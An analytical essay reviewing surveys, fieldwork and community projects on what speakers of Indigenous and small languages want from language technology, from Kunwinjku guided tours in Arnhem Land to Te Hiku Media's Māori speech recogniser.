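Groups disagree most sharply about translation. For *Ethical Considerations for Machine Translation of Indigenous Languages*, Mager, Mager and colleagues (2023) surveyed 22 activists, teachers and community leaders from Indigenous peoples of the Americas, including Aymara, Maya, Mixe, Nahua, Quechua and Zapotec people. They recruited respondents through project websites, social media, existing contacts and a public call. They also held longer conversations with a Mixe activist and a Chatino linguist.

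A strong majority of respondents thought machine translation would benefit their language, which surprised the researchers. Respondents hoped to use it in hospitals and government offices, to support teaching, and to raise the language's status. Fifteen chose everyday conversation as a suitable topic, and 14 chose each of science and education, culture and traditions, and medicine and health.

Some respondents also expected bad translations of ideas that exist only in their language, and one feared that experts would standardise a language with many local varieties. Several wanted ceremonies or sacred songs kept out. A few worried that outsiders would be able to follow a community's internal meetings, where using the language keeps decisions private. These fears help explain why respondents split almost evenly on whether to release an experimental translator. The published percentages add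 up to slightly more than 100%, but they are consistent with 12 people in favour and 10 against.

Seventeen of the 22 respondents said their community had no restrictions on sharing the language with outsiders. They agreed less about who should own data from a project. About 29% of answers named the community, 21% the speakers who took part, and 17% the outside research group. One respondent distrusted universities because academics and libraries held recordings that the respondent's people couldn't access.

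In Canada, by contrast, only the Inuit showed much interest in translation, according to the report by Roland Kuhn that Bird quotes. Kuhn was summarising conversations, so he doesn't say how many communities took part or what they were asked. Some of the communities least interested in technology presumably never talked to the team, which built language software, so it is more telling that most of those that did showed little interest in translation.

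The team's projects fit his account. *The Indigenous Languages Technology project at NRC Canada* (Kuhn, Davis and colleagues, 2020) describes transcription aids, predictive text, audiobooks that highlight words as they are read aloud, and translation experiments for Inuktut, the Inuit language in Canada. In 2022, the National Research Council Canada also funded work on synthetic voices for language teachers, with partners including a school board and a Mohawk language society.

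Several things could explain why the two sets of answers differ. Some of the Latin American languages have millions of speakers, and people who don't speak much Spanish need help at a clinic. Mexico and Bolivia also recognise Indigenous languages as national languages, which, according to Mager and colleagues, obliges the state to translate its laws and official documents. The Inuit exception fits this, since Inuktut is an official language of Nunavut and its government has documents to translate. The questions also differed. Mager and colleagues asked people directly about translation, while Kuhn reported what communities were typically more interested in, so the same person could say that translation would help and that a learning app matters more.

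### A national survey in Indonesia

Indonesia offers a useful contrast because its regional languages range from Javanese, with tens of millions of speakers, to languages with almost none. Al Kautsar, Susanto and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Indonesians Really Need from Language Technology?*, analysed 811 valid responses to an online questionnaire from late 2024. The respondents spoke 70 of the country's more than 700 languages. They rated how important it was to have various tools in their regional language, and the researchers turned the ratings into a score between 0 and 1:

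$$\text{importance} = \frac{3N_{\text{very important}} + 2N_{\text{important}} + N_{\text{not very important}}}{3N_{\text{all}}}$$

A tool would score 0.67 if every respondent rated it "important". Search engines scored highest at 0.86, followed by translation at 0.77. Grammar checkers, text-to-speech and speech-to-text all scored between 0.67 and 0.70. Digital assistants came last at 0.66, so the average respondent still rated them about "important".

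Translation ranked second, but its position is less certain because the researchers scored it differently. Respondents could tick any of five uses for translation. Three or more ticks counted as "very important" and one or two as "important", so nobody could rate it "not very important". Respondents most often chose translation from a regional language into Indonesian, the national language.

Ratings also varied with how endangered a language was. The 196 speakers of threatened languages rated all six tools 4% to 9% higher than the whole sample did. The 17 speakers of moribund languages, the most endangered group, rated grammar checkers 35% lower and speech-to-text 28% lower, but they valued search as much as everyone else did.

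Al Kautsar and colleagues infer that developers should act before a language becomes moribund, because its speakers may later lose interest. This is a guess based on 17 people. To explain the result, they interviewed a government official, who said that the Beilel community had declined help with reviving its language. The few people who still partly understand Beilel communicate in other languages, such as Kabola. The official's explanation for the refusal may be right, but it comes from one person outside the community.

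### What researchers say communities want

Much of the evidence from Australia also comes from outsiders. Between October 2022 and June 2023, Cooper and colleagues interviewed 17 researchers who worked on language technology in or with Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander communities. They began with people they knew who had published on such projects, and asked them to recommend others. The interviews lasted about an hour each and covered how technologists should work with communities and what part technology should play in keeping languages in use. Cooper and colleagues then sorted the answers into themes.

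All 17 said that a project must start with a community's need, that recognising a need takes a long relationship, and that researchers should explain at the outset what each side will gain. Many warned against starting with a technology and looking for a use for it. Several preferred archives to apps, because "apps and websites are disposable" and communities need the data in a form that lasts.

Most of those asked said communities wanted technology mainly to help pass on their culture through language. For some, that meant better ways to label and search old recordings. Others wanted support for contact languages, such as Kriol, or for Aboriginal sign languages. Several suggested building a tool with one community, then reusing its basic structure as a "digital shell" that other communities could fill with their own words and recordings.

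From these answers, Cooper and colleagues developed a recommended cycle of engagement:

1. Ask the community about its goals for the language, for instance by demonstrating existing tools at a community event and asking how people might adapt them.
2. Build relationships through the community's representative bodies as well as with individuals.
3. Agree on how to make decisions and who will control the project's resources and results.
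4. Make data collection worthwhile in itself, for example by teaching people about the technology as they record.
5. Store the results where the community can still reach them after the project ends.
6. Adapt the tool for other places only after it works in one or two communities, and start again with their needs.

They also want conference reviewers to judge how researchers worked with a community as well as how accurate their system is. That would address the incentives for quick work on many languages, though reviewers might find it hard to check a researcher's claim to have a good relationship with the community.

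The cycle is sensible, but its first step could bias the answers, because if engineers arrive with a recogniser and a translator, people are likely to discuss recognisers and translators. The later steps also need more time than many projects have. Marmion and colleagues found that funding for Australian language activities usually lasted one to three years, while about a third of the activities had no planned end. Cooper and colleagues offer the cycle for others to test and don't compare projects that followed it with projects that didn't.

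The authors acknowledge that most of the interviewees were not Indigenous, that none came from a Torres Strait Islander community, and that recruiting through their own networks may have left out people with different views. All three authors were at Google Research when they did the work.

These researchers have probably seen more failed projects than any single speaker has, so they are a good source on what goes wrong, but a weaker one on what communities want. Someone who has spent ten years building relationships and archives is likely to think them important, and the researchers' answers don't cover communities that refused to work with them.

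For *Building Better* (2024), Ousidhoum, Beloucif and Mohammad surveyed 81 people who do NLP work on languages with little or moderate amounts of data. Among those who had noticed shortcomings in the available resources, 78% complained of too little data and 54% said the tools didn't match what users needed. More than two-thirds of all respondents had at least once gone without proper credit for their work, such as pay for labelling data or authorship of a paper.

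The complaint about scarce data comes from people whose work depends on data, so it isn't good evidence that speakers feel the same shortage. But 60% of the respondents in *Building Better* said they wanted to build technology for their own languages, so some of them were also speaking as members of a language community. Similarly, three Chakma people from the region co-wrote *Re-educating Educated Ones* (2026), a study of the Chakma language of Bangladesh. Researchers from the community are more likely than outsiders to understand an answer and know its history. They still need to ask other people, since someone with a university career may want different things from a cousin who farms.

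### Chatbots in the classroom

*How K-12 Teachers Adapt Generative AI to Local Classroom Demands* (2025) describes a teacher of English and Sepedi, an official language of South Africa. She wanted ChatGPT to explain concepts in her students' home language, but its Sepedi was wrong or badly used. Meta AI immediately refused requests in smaller languages, and teachers then gave up on using those languages. ChatGPT's mistakes, by contrast, sometimes encouraged them to try again.

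A bad answer can keep a teacher interested longer than a refusal, but it may also put errors into a lesson. In the Indonesian survey, 87% of respondents knew that digital assistants and similar tools could be wrong, but only 46% regularly checked the answers.

Another teacher in the same study, who prepared lessons for Indigenous students, said that with an accurate AI they would not always have to consult community members. That would save time, but the consultations also bring speakers into the school, and a community might want them to continue even if the chatbot were always right. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), a project with educators in Hawaiʻi, instead involves them in designing tools for auditing AI systems, since an auditor who doesn't know the culture can miss the harm.

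These accounts describe the teachers' experience with particular products, some of which have since changed. They show that teachers want help in local languages, but not how many speakers would choose a chatbot over other help.

### Which tools each group asked for

The table compares the answers. A dash means that the study gives no clear answer.

| Who answered | Teaching and learning | Archives and search | Speech recognition | Translation |
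|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers of 86 activities in Australia (Marmion and colleagues) | Classes, camps and teaching materials | Access to recordings, dictionaries and textbooks helped 35% succeed | – | – |
| 17 researchers in Australia (Cooper and colleagues) | Most stressed passing on culture through language | Several wanted recordings that are easier to search | – | Where a local need arises |
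| 23 teachers in North America (Liu and colleagues) | One said no to learning apps | Old written records help them recover words | Four said no, one of the comments very strongly | – |
| 22 activists, teachers and leaders in the Americas (Mager and colleagues) | Hoped that translation would support teaching | One wanted access to academics' recordings | – | A strong majority saw benefits |
| Communities in Canada, as Kuhn reported | Usually preferred tools for learning and use | – | – | Little interest, except among the Inuit |
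| 811 people in Indonesia (Al Kautsar and colleagues) | – | Search engines ranked first | Fifth of six tools | Second, on a different scale |

In every study that covered teaching, people wanted help with it. People also repeatedly mentioned access to existing material, which may be cheaper to provide than a new recogniser. Opinions varied most on translation.

What people want from language technology depends partly on how many speakers the language has. People who share a widely spoken language and use it daily want to search, read and deal with offices in it. If only a few elders speak the language and everyone else is learning, a translation tool may matter less than an hour with an elder or a good recording of one.

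People's priorities also seem to depend on which other languages they know. Al Kautsar and colleagues cite a survey of 327 speakers of German dialects, who ranked digital assistants above translation, the reverse of the Indonesian order. Most of them presumably read standard German, so they have little need for translation from it. A planner who knew only the number of speakers or the amount of data would probably miss this difference.

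### What these samples cannot show

None of the studies sampled respondents at random, and the smaller ones would be imprecise even if they had. In Mager and colleagues' survey, 12 of 22 respondents favoured releasing an experimental translator. Even if those 22 had been a random sample, support in the population they were drawn from could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 73%.

A larger sample doesn't correct for who chooses to answer. In the Indonesian survey, 83% of respondents had an undergraduate or graduate education, and nearly all used a computer or phone regularly. The questionnaire was online, so people without internet access couldn't say what they needed. Liu and colleagues asked teachers, who are more likely than other people to want teaching aids. Parents who have stopped using a language with their children hardly appear in any of these studies, although their decisions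 largely determine whether the language survives.

The small studies are better at showing that a view exists and why someone holds it. One teacher's objection to speech recognition is enough to disprove the claim that every community wants it, and one respondent's hope for translation in hospitals disproves the claim that Indigenous people have no use for it. A project can ask about both locally, but it can't use either to predict the next community's answer.

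The way researchers ask also limits what they can learn, because people can call a tool useful without giving anything up for it. A better survey would ask them to divide an imaginary budget between software, teachers' wages, recording equipment and travel to visit speakers. It would also let them request things no engineer had thought of. *Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English* (2025) points out that Indigenous people are less likely to start language technology projects, set the technical goals or control the budgets. Until that changes, most surveys will record their responses to plans made by others.

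## Fieldwork in Arnhem Land and the case for building for contact languages

Bird's fieldwork gives a different kind of evidence from the surveys, because he returned to Kunwinjku speakers in Arnhem Land, in the far north of Australia, over several years and saw which of his plans they took up and which they ignored. *Centering the Speech Community* (Bird and Yibarbuk, 2024) describes this work in alternating voices. Dean Yibarbuk, a senior elder who speaks 16 languages, supported inviting Bird to work there as chair of the boards of a local school and a ranger organisation.

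Bird arrived in 2016 hoping to collect a million words of transcribed Kunwinjku speech and then build the usual language technologies. He describes himself as a settler Australian of English and German descent, trained in computer science and linguistics. So the evidence about what people in Arnhem Land want is an outsider's interpretation, except where Yibarbuk and a few others speak in their own words.

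### The transcripts nobody wanted to make

At first hardly anyone helped Bird. People he had asked for stories didn't turn up, or came only to say that something else was happening. When he explained language technology to elders, they changed the subject or politely drifted away. From 2017 he worked in Kabulwarnamyo, a settlement of about 50 people. For five months of the year, visitors can reach it only by light plane. His team held six two-week workshops on language and technology there over three years. Some people tried transcribing but soon tired of it. They liked discussing words and their cultural significance, and nobody asked for machine translation.

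Bird found that when people did write something down from a recording, they wrote only enough to retell the story aloud. Such notes are of little use for training a speech recogniser.

Bird's essay *Must NLP be Extractive?* (2024) suggests that Kunwinjku speakers may avoid writing because they fear embarrassment, rather than because they don't care about it. Kunwinjku had recently acquired a standard spelling, so people knew that there was a correct way to write and that they didn't know it. Which reason is right matters for design, because help with spelling might overcome embarrassment but would do nothing for someone who sees no point in writing.

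### Sparse transcription

*Sparse Transcription* (Bird, 2020) proposes a method that requires less of speakers. Bird blames the shortage of transcripts on three habits: writing down individual speech sounds, writing down everything, and transcribing before doing any other work on the recording.

The first habit causes trouble because words overlap in fast speech. An English speaker who says "ten pin" often says something like "tempin", with no clean break between the words. For Na, a language of China, a program trained on five hours of transcribed speech still got roughly one sound in every six to eight wrong. Usually only a linguist can then correct the sounds and work out the words. Speakers are much better at recognising and explaining whole words.

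The method therefore starts from words:

1. The team builds a glossary by asking speakers for words and meanings and adding any existing word lists. Ideally it also records someone saying each word.
2. A program divides longer recordings at the pauses for breath, and a person checks the divisions.
3. Speakers explain what each stretch means, aloud or in writing, usually in a more widely known language.
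4. A program searches the recordings for words in the glossary and marks each likely match with a level of confidence.
5. People confirm or reject the guesses. They write out in full only the stretches that interest them, and add any new words to the glossary.
6. The program calculates how much of each stretch still lacks a transcript, then searches again with the larger glossary.

The resulting transcript has gaps, but a ranger could still use it to find every place in ten hours of recordings where an elder mentions a particular plant. The 2020 paper only proposed a design, and it left open how the program should find the words and what its users would see on the screen.

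In *Learning From Failure*, Le Ferrand, Bird and Besacier (2022) tested step 5 with six speakers in two Arnhem Land towns. Their app played a word and then a sentence, and the speaker pressed a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button to show whether the sentence contained the word. Only one of the six understood the task straight away. One man thought the researchers were testing his memory. Another treated the word and the sentence as parts of one story and gave a thumbs-up when he could easily connect them.

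Even the man who understood the task had trouble with it. The app played *karrikadjung*, "we follow it", and then a sentence with *karrikadjuy*, "we followed it". In Kunwinjku the tense is part of the word, so he could reasonably have answered yes or no, but he explained the difference instead.

The program was also bad at finding words. In the second town, only about 10% of the sentences contained the word they were supposed to. But Le Ferrand and colleagues saw much the same behaviour in the first town, where 57% of the sentences contained the right word, so poor accuracy can't be the whole explanation. They concluded that people expected to teach visitors about their language and country, and that the app gave them almost no way to do it.

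*Fashioning Local Designs from Generic Speech Technologies in an Australian Aboriginal Community* (Le Ferrand, Bird and Besacier, 2022) describes the team's next attempt. The team had noticed that speakers broke words into syllables when teaching. The new app suggested syllables it had detected in a recording, and users dragged these together to spell the word. The recordings came from a conversation about kinship terms and respectful speech, which elders had said young people were losing. The detector was still mediocre. It scored about 44% on a measure that accounts for both missed syllables and false alarms, and lower on single words.

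The three people who tried versions of this app understood it much better. One woman began building extra words without being asked, and said she would like to write more confidently in her language and to download the app later. Le Ferrand and colleagues had intended to produce written records, but they think participants mainly saw the app as a way to practise writing. Three people are too few to establish what the community wants, but the woman's request is evidence against the idea that speakers of a mainly oral language have no use for writing tools.

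### COVID-19 advice in Yolŋu communities

Bird's best-known example of a message that translation couldn't fix comes from the Yolŋu people of north-east Arnhem Land, who speak other languages. Early in the pandemic, officials told everyone there to wash their hands and "stand apart from each other". Waṉambi, Bulkanhawuy and colleagues (2020) objected to this approach in a passage of *Caring for Yolŋu and ways of life during COVID 19* that Bird quotes at length.

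They complained that the authorities had bypassed the Elders and picked one person to carry the news. Nobody had given Yolŋu people a chance to negotiate what the right story was or how best to share it. The advice protected the "biomedical body" but not what they call the Yolŋu body, which includes a person's family and clan. Bird adds that many families couldn't have followed the instruction anyway, because their houses were overcrowded. Charles Sturt University's *Academics explore what self-isolation in a pandemic looks like*, which is about other communities in the Northern Territory, puts the average remote household at 12 to 15 people.

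Even a perfect translation would have kept all these faults. Bird suggests that "stay in your family groups" would have made more sense than telling people to stand apart. He also mentions that the standard tsunami advice to run to higher ground could have sent villagers on the Indonesian island of Flores into landslides.

The choice of language still mattered. The organisation Why Warriors made a series of videos in Yolŋu Matha, the language of north-east Arnhem Land, because Yolŋu people wanted the *dhuḏi-dhäwu*, the "deep true story" of the disease. *CORONAVIRUS No 9 Yolŋu Matha* covers the meaning of the name COVID-19, and *CORONAVIRUS No 16 Yolngu Matha* covers traditional Yolŋu law on social distancing, which suggests that officials could have built on an idea people already had. In another health project that Bird describes, educators and Yolŋu participants discussed how to explain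 each new concept in the local language as it came up, and so found misunderstandings they would have missed with a finished leaflet.

Neither Bird nor the passage he quotes gives figures for how many people misunderstood or ignored the official advice. The case is good evidence that instructions can be correctly worded and still unsuitable. It is weaker evidence against translation software itself, because a clinic might still use good software for the back-and-forth conversation that Yolŋu people wanted.

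### Eight guided tours

The recordings people were happy to make grew out of a local custom. When visitors come to Kabulwarnamyo, someone shows them around so they stay safe and don't disturb a sacred site. Bird asked his main language teacher, Kamarrang Stuart Guymala, for a tour in Kunwinjku. Guymala objected that Bird already knew the place, then laughed and agreed to pretend. Afterwards they swapped roles, and Bird named the same things in plain English for a recording on Guymala's phone. Guymala wanted to be able to give tours in Australian English, which carries more prestige than Aboriginal English.

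Bird eventually recorded eight people, seven men and one woman, guiding him along the same route. Its 18 stops included a spring, a pandanus grove, the satellite dish and the founder's grave. At each stop he asked "what's this?" or about the place, and the guide decided what Bird needed to know. The eight tours lasted 1 hour 41 minutes in total, with the shortest taking six minutes and the longest nearly 24.

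Bird replayed the tours while walking the route alone, using his surroundings to help him work out the words. He also went through recordings with Guymala phrase by phrase, repeating each one until Guymala stopped correcting him. Bird, who was the one who wanted a full transcript, then did the tedious work of transcribing all eight tours himself.

Before each tour, Bird explained why he was in the community and that the recording would help him and other newcomers learn about the place and behave properly there. He said he would put the tours on mobile phones so that people could listen as they walked. He asked the guides not to reveal secret knowledge, offered the standard rate for cultural work, and told them they could stop at any time or try again another day, and one man asked to redo his tour. Yibarbuk had approved the route, which avoided secret places and most other people's conversations.

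Bird keeps the recordings private to respect what the guides agreed to. He reasons that people can give informed consent only if they understand how others will use their words, and that he could be sure of the uses only by keeping the recordings in the community. He also argues that the recordings make little sense elsewhere, since listeners can't see what a guide is pointing at when he or she says "this one".

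The second reason is weaker than the first. Le Ferrand and colleagues trained their syllable detector on about 35 minutes of speech that included guided tours of Aboriginal towns, so a machine can learn from such recordings wherever it is. The agreement with the guides prevents this use at Kabulwarnamyo. Privacy also prevents other researchers from checking Bird's transcripts or testing his account of the tours against them. He presented the work at a conference whose special theme was open data, and acknowledged that it lacked the reproducibility his colleagues expect.

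Bird reports that every guide expressed pleasure in the activity. That evidence calls for some caution, because he was paying them and Bird and Yibarbuk describe local people smiling and nodding at newcomers they don't understand. Attendance is better evidence, since people had avoided his earlier recording sessions but were eager to give their own version of the tour, even after watching others do it.

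### What Yibarbuk wanted from the newcomer

Yibarbuk's passages explain why the tours worked. He wants people who come to Arnhem Land to learn how to behave, and compares this knowledge to a passport that lets them go anywhere and sit with people. They first need to learn the kinship system, which determines what people call each other. In his view, shouting "Dean" at him in the community is as rude as pointing.

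Besides the tours, the collaboration produced two very simple tools. For the first, Bird tried photographing new acquaintances and recording the right term of address for each. Taking portraits made him too uncomfortable, and he realised only a year later that selfies, which people already took together, would work just as well. For the second, he said a phrase into his phone during shared work, let someone correct him, and added an English translation. He named each 10–15 second file after its English meaning, then quizzed himself from the list. Yibarbuk preferred this to the days when Bird was "writing everything down in notebooks".

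Yibarbuk found Bird's slow Kunwinjku sentences tiresome and told him to mix Kunwinjku words into his English, as local people do when they discuss outside matters. Bird and Yibarbuk connect this advice with the word *kunwok*, which means "language" but also covers stories, knowledge and the land. In this sense, a newcomer who knows how to treat people is learning the language even if his grammar is poor.

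In the joint account, Yibarbuk, a local elder with real authority, supports Bird's conclusions. But one elder can't speak for all Kunwinjku speakers, and Yibarbuk was less hostile to conventional technology than Bird became. He saw promise in literacy tools and access to information for the school and the ranger programme, which both deal with the outside world.

All three tools mainly taught an adult visitor, although elders worry that children aren't learning enough Kunwinjku vocabulary. The community gained a more respectful colleague who helped in its school, which its leaders clearly valued. Bird and Yibarbuk say they have begun to explore whether a newcomer's learning also prompts older people to teach the young. Their paper doesn't measure this, so although the tools meet one local aim, their effect on the more urgent aim of teaching children is unknown.

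### Contact languages for recognition and translation

*Must NLP be Extractive?* draws on these experiences to make an argument about nearly all the world's languages. About 500 are "institutional", meaning that governments, schools or wider trade support them and many people read and write them. Bird counts the other 6,500 or so as oral languages, which people use locally. He argues that their speakers ask an elder for information instead of looking it up, tell children stories instead of handing them books, and deal with outsiders in a contact language.

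Bird concludes that engineers should build speech recognition and machine translation for contact languages. As he described in his multipolar model, local people can interpret between a contact language and the languages around it. Recognisers that fail on their variety of English hamper them more than the lack of a Kunwinjku recogniser does. A Kunwinjku speaker reporting a fire, for example, will probably use Aboriginal English. If the telephone system can't process the report, adding Kunwinjku to it won't help.

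This proposal has a lot in its favour. A single improved recogniser could serve speakers of many local languages, and engineers would start with far more data. It also fits the behaviour of Kunwinjku speakers, who used English with outsiders and never asked Bird's team for translation.

The recommendation doesn't remove the problem of extraction, however. Aboriginal English belongs to the same people whose Kunwinjku recordings Bird keeps private. Improving the recogniser would mean recording them, and they could reasonably demand the same explanations, pay and limits on use. A community still has a claim to its recordings when its members switch to English, even if there is, as Bird says, "plenty of work" for data-hungry methods on institutional languages.

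### Relational NLP

For oral languages, Bird wants tools that help people learn from other people. His example is a woman in Switzerland who wants to learn ancestral food practices from her grandmother in Nigeria. An African scholar suggested a translation app. Bird pointed out that the app would need to learn from private family conversations, choose among more than 20 dialects of Yorùbá, and find words for ingredients that have no English name. The woman already mixed some Yorùbá into her English and wanted to learn more of it. Bird would give her an assistant that helps with an occasional word while she and her grandmother talk.

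He calls this approach "relational NLP" because it treats language as something people do in relationship to each other and to a place. He contrasts it with rule-based NLP, which from the 1960s treated language as a code, and with the statistical methods that have treated it as data since the 1990s. A relational app for Kabulwarnamyo might detect where a learner is standing, estimate how much Kunwinjku she knows from her recent speech, and suggest a few words to try with the person beside her. The software would still process language, but success would mean that she talks to more people and understands them better.

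Bird lists ten assumptions that he thinks the usual approach gets wrong. These matter most:

| Assumption | Bird's objection |
|---|---|
| Language technology has to imitate human communication | It can help people communicate for themselves |
| Every language has a standard spelling or would benefit from one | The Kunwinjku standard made some people less confident about writing |
| Everyone reads their local language, or wants to | Many people do their reading and writing in a contact language |
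| People use one language at a time and keep it pure | Kunwinjku speakers mix languages, and Yibarbuk advised Bird to do so |
| A technology has to work everywhere to be worth building | The guided tours are useful because they belong to one place |
| Enough processing of text will eventually produce meaning | Meaning depends on the people talking, their history and their surroundings |

Several of these objections would be sound even if relational NLP failed. An engineer who assumes that everyone can read Kunwinjku will build a text interface that few people in Kabulwarnamyo can use. The Swiss example is less suitable, because Yorùbá has tens of millions of speakers, a standard spelling and a written literature. Yorùbá is one of the institutional languages, for which Bird recommends translation. The example of the grandmother's kitchen shows that a family can want relational tools in a large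 written language, but the same family may well want a translator for other purposes.

### From one settlement to 6,500 languages

Reviewers told Bird and Yibarbuk that their findings might not apply elsewhere, especially where newcomers and residents share no language. The two replied that they were using abduction, or inferring the most likely explanation of what happened, rather than generalising from a sample. In their view, people rejected the data collection because they understood language as a social practice, while the outsider had treated it as data.

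Several other possible explanations weaken this inference. The transcription was dull, the spelling embarrassed people, the first app was confusing, and Bird initially knew almost nobody. The syllable app, the closest thing to a test, suggests that people would work on written Kunwinjku when the task was clear and the topic mattered to them. That fits Bird's advice to start from local aims, but it doesn't support a general rule against text tools for oral languages.

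Bird also gives counterexamples himself. In *Reflections on the Design of Indigenous PhD Projects* (2024), he writes that "extractive approaches work in many places" and that he took part in such work in Cameroon, Papua New Guinea and Brazil. Community leaders usually agreed to the project, and qualified local people did the language work for pay. He accepts that Indigenous groups are exercising self-determination when they choose this. He claims that many Indigenous communities in Australia don't respond this way, which is a much narrower claim than one about 6,500 languages.

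The large number also hides big differences. Bird and Yibarbuk give this breakdown:

| Group | Languages | Typical (median) number of speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional | 490 | From 277,000 to 263 million, depending on the subgroup |
| Oral, "developing" | 1,637 | 34,100 |
| Oral, "vigorous" | 1,963 | 12,900 |
| Oral, "threatened" | 1,641 | 2,800 |
| Oral, no longer learnt by children | 1,437 | From 12 to 1,500, where speakers remain |

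About a quarter of the oral languages are "developing", which on this scale means some people already use a standardised written form. Another 330 languages are dormant, so their learners have no fluent speaker to follow around a village and may depend entirely on old texts and recordings. Bird and Yibarbuk limit their paper to the three groups of oral languages that children still learn, 5,241 in all, but *Must NLP be Extractive?* drops that limit. The border between oral and contact languages is also unclear, since Bird counts creoles such as Kriol as contact languages in one paper and, with Yibarbuk, as oral languages in another.

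If Kunwinjku speakers in even one settlement don't want machine translation, then not every community wants it. Bird and Yibarbuk's method of finding out what a community wants can also be used elsewhere. They suggest that an engineer working on Irish should distinguish people who grow up speaking it in the Gaeltacht, Ireland's Irish-speaking districts, from English speakers who learn it later and may rely more on writing. The engineer might then build different tools from those in Arnhem Land, or quite conventional ones.

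However, this method is slow. Bird estimates that building relationships and agreeing on governance adds at least a year to a doctoral project, and he thinks the relationships have to continue after it ends. Very few of the 6,500 languages are likely to get a researcher who works this way. This favours cheap tools that a community can adapt without waiting for a visiting scholar, though it doesn't justify collecting data without consent.

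### Small languages whose speakers ask for more

A funder who treated the figure of 500 as a cut-off could refuse tools to people who have asked for them. Most of Mager and colleagues' respondents in the Americas welcomed machine translation, and Māori speakers in New Zealand have built speech recognition for their own language. Even transcription has local uses. *Learning through transcription* (Bettinson and Bird, 2022) lists language learning and access to heritage materials among people's own reasons for transcribing.

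Bird's position leaves room for such requests, since he defends a community's right to choose a conventional data project. But a busy funder can apply "contact languages are the appropriate target" more easily than "spend a few years finding out", and the easier rule is wrong wherever speakers want more. The contact-language proposal works better as a default for engineers who haven't heard from a community. Once its members have said what they want, engineers should follow that instead.

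### Text, meaning and the models of late 2026

Bird's boldest premise is that there is "no path from textual sequences to meaning". He compares the chatbots of the 2020s with those of the 1960s and attributes their popularity largely to the Eliza effect, people's tendency to see a mind behind fluent text. The effect is named after ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly rephrased its users' statements as questions.

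That comparison no longer holds. As of late 2026, language models can complete software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved mathematical conjectures that people had failed to prove for decades. A program can't do that by rearranging phrases it doesn't understand in any useful sense. If understanding a text includes drawing the right conclusions from it and acting on them correctly, the best models can do this in languages with plenty of data.

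Bird's defenders have two replies. The first is that developers now also train models on images, sound and the results of the models' own actions, so the models' success doesn't prove that text alone is enough. The second is that if meaning consists of taking part in a shared life, as Bird's sources tend to hold, no number of correct inferences is enough for it. This second reply makes the premise true by definition, so the premise can't predict which tools will fail.

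A narrower version of the claim is much easier to defend. A model can't work out what a guide means by "this one" without data on where he is standing, and it can't learn a family's story that nobody has recorded. With so little Kunwinjku text, it may also make mistakes that few outsiders would notice. These are limits of access and data, so they could shrink if the community chose to supply more.

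The contact-language proposal depends on which languages people use for which purposes, not on the bold premise, and Bird himself recommends recognition and translation for English. A better model would not have resolved the Yolŋu complaint about COVID-19 either. Its output could have included the point that families of 12 can't stand apart in a small house, but the Elders would still have wanted to decide what the right story was and who should tell it.

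## Projects run by communities

Outsiders started most of the projects described so far, and communities then accepted, changed or ignored them. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in Kaitāia in the far north of New Zealand, built its own speech recogniser because it had thousands of hours of recordings in te reo Māori, the Māori language, and transcribing them by hand was too slow.

### From a radio archive to a recogniser

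Five tribes of the Far North have collectively owned the station Te Hiku Media since it opened in 1990. *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* (Te Hiku Media, 2022) recounts the station's history. One presenter, Cissy Midtgard, interviewed elders on many subjects, mainly so that listeners could hear how they spoke. Staff also took tape recorders to community meetings. In May 2013, elders and other native speakers met and passed two resolutions that began the station's move to digital media. Putting the archive online mattered because 84% of the tribes' members live outside the Far North.

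In 2017, staff began transcribing interviews with elders and marking expressions found only in the region. This was slow work, but a recogniser that could speed it up would itself need transcribed speech to learn from. The team avoided the problem by asking people to read out phrases, so that it had the text before it had the sound. It collected the readings like this:

1. Staff explained the aim to elders and invited them to the station to read phrases aloud.
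2. This produced too little speech, and the recogniser also needed to hear children, middle-aged people and learners. The team therefore opened the reading to everyone through an app.
3. It announced a contest with a $5,000 prize for the group that submitted the most recordings. *Chicken-and-egg problem* (2022) describes how staff contacted every Māori community group they could find, including dance troupes and canoe-racing teams.
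4. Within ten days they had 310 hours of speech matched with text.

More than 2,500 people signed up and read over 200,000 phrases, according to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*. That averages about 80 phrases and seven minutes per person, though one educator, Te Mihinga Komen, read 4,000. She said that people trusted the station because it promised to act as guardian, not owner, of their recordings. The station also put this promise into a "Kaitiakitanga", or guardianship, licence.

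The team trained its first recogniser with DeepSpeech, free software from Mozilla. *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) reports that the training data later grew from about 400 hours to 5,000 and that the word error rate fell from 27% to 10%. The team also replaced the software during this time, so the improvement can't be attributed to the extra data alone. The 310 hours from the contest, which got the recogniser started, would make up only about 6% of the larger collection.

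Te Hiku Media measured the 10% on its own test recordings. ElevenLabs, a commercial company, reports 15.6% for Māori in *Free Maori Speech to Text Transcription*, but on a different test, so the two figures don't show which recogniser is better. Speech that mixes Māori and English is harder to recognise. NVIDIA gives an accuracy of 92% for Māori and 82% for mixed speech.

### A better score with a worse transcript

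Te Hiku Media's speech recogniser often missed the second speaker's words in an interview. The organisation's language specialists made a one-hour test from radio news items, which usually contain a presenter and two interview clips. The engineers then joined recordings of different speakers to give the recogniser more examples of speaker changes. The new version handled these changes better, and its word error rate fell.

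However, the new version was worse at transcribing the local dialect. Many native speakers in the Far North pronounce "wh" as "h", so they say *whakarongo*, "to listen", as *hakarongo*. The spelling stays the same, and earlier versions had always got it right. The new version sometimes wrote *whakamua*, "forward", as *haka mua*, which Leoni and colleagues call gibberish.

The team refused to release this version of the program. They suspected that 930 hours of added English had caused it to write every "h" sound as "h". They added about 90 hours of recordings with plenty of regional variation and more than 500 hours of artificially mixed Māori and English, which fixed the fault and lowered the error rate further. The new version confused *ko* and *kua*, two words that can begin a sentence, but the specialists would have accepted this because either word was grammatical.

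This episode is good evidence for community control. A team that looked only at the average score, which had improved, would have released a recogniser that misspelled the speech of the people who owned it. At Te Hiku Media, two or three language specialists reviewed each version with three or four engineers and could hold it back. A large company that hired Māori specialists would still have less reason to delay a product over one region's pronunciation. Everyone who wrote the account works for Te Hiku Media, though they describe their own model's mistakes in detail.

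### Who uses the tools and who pays for them

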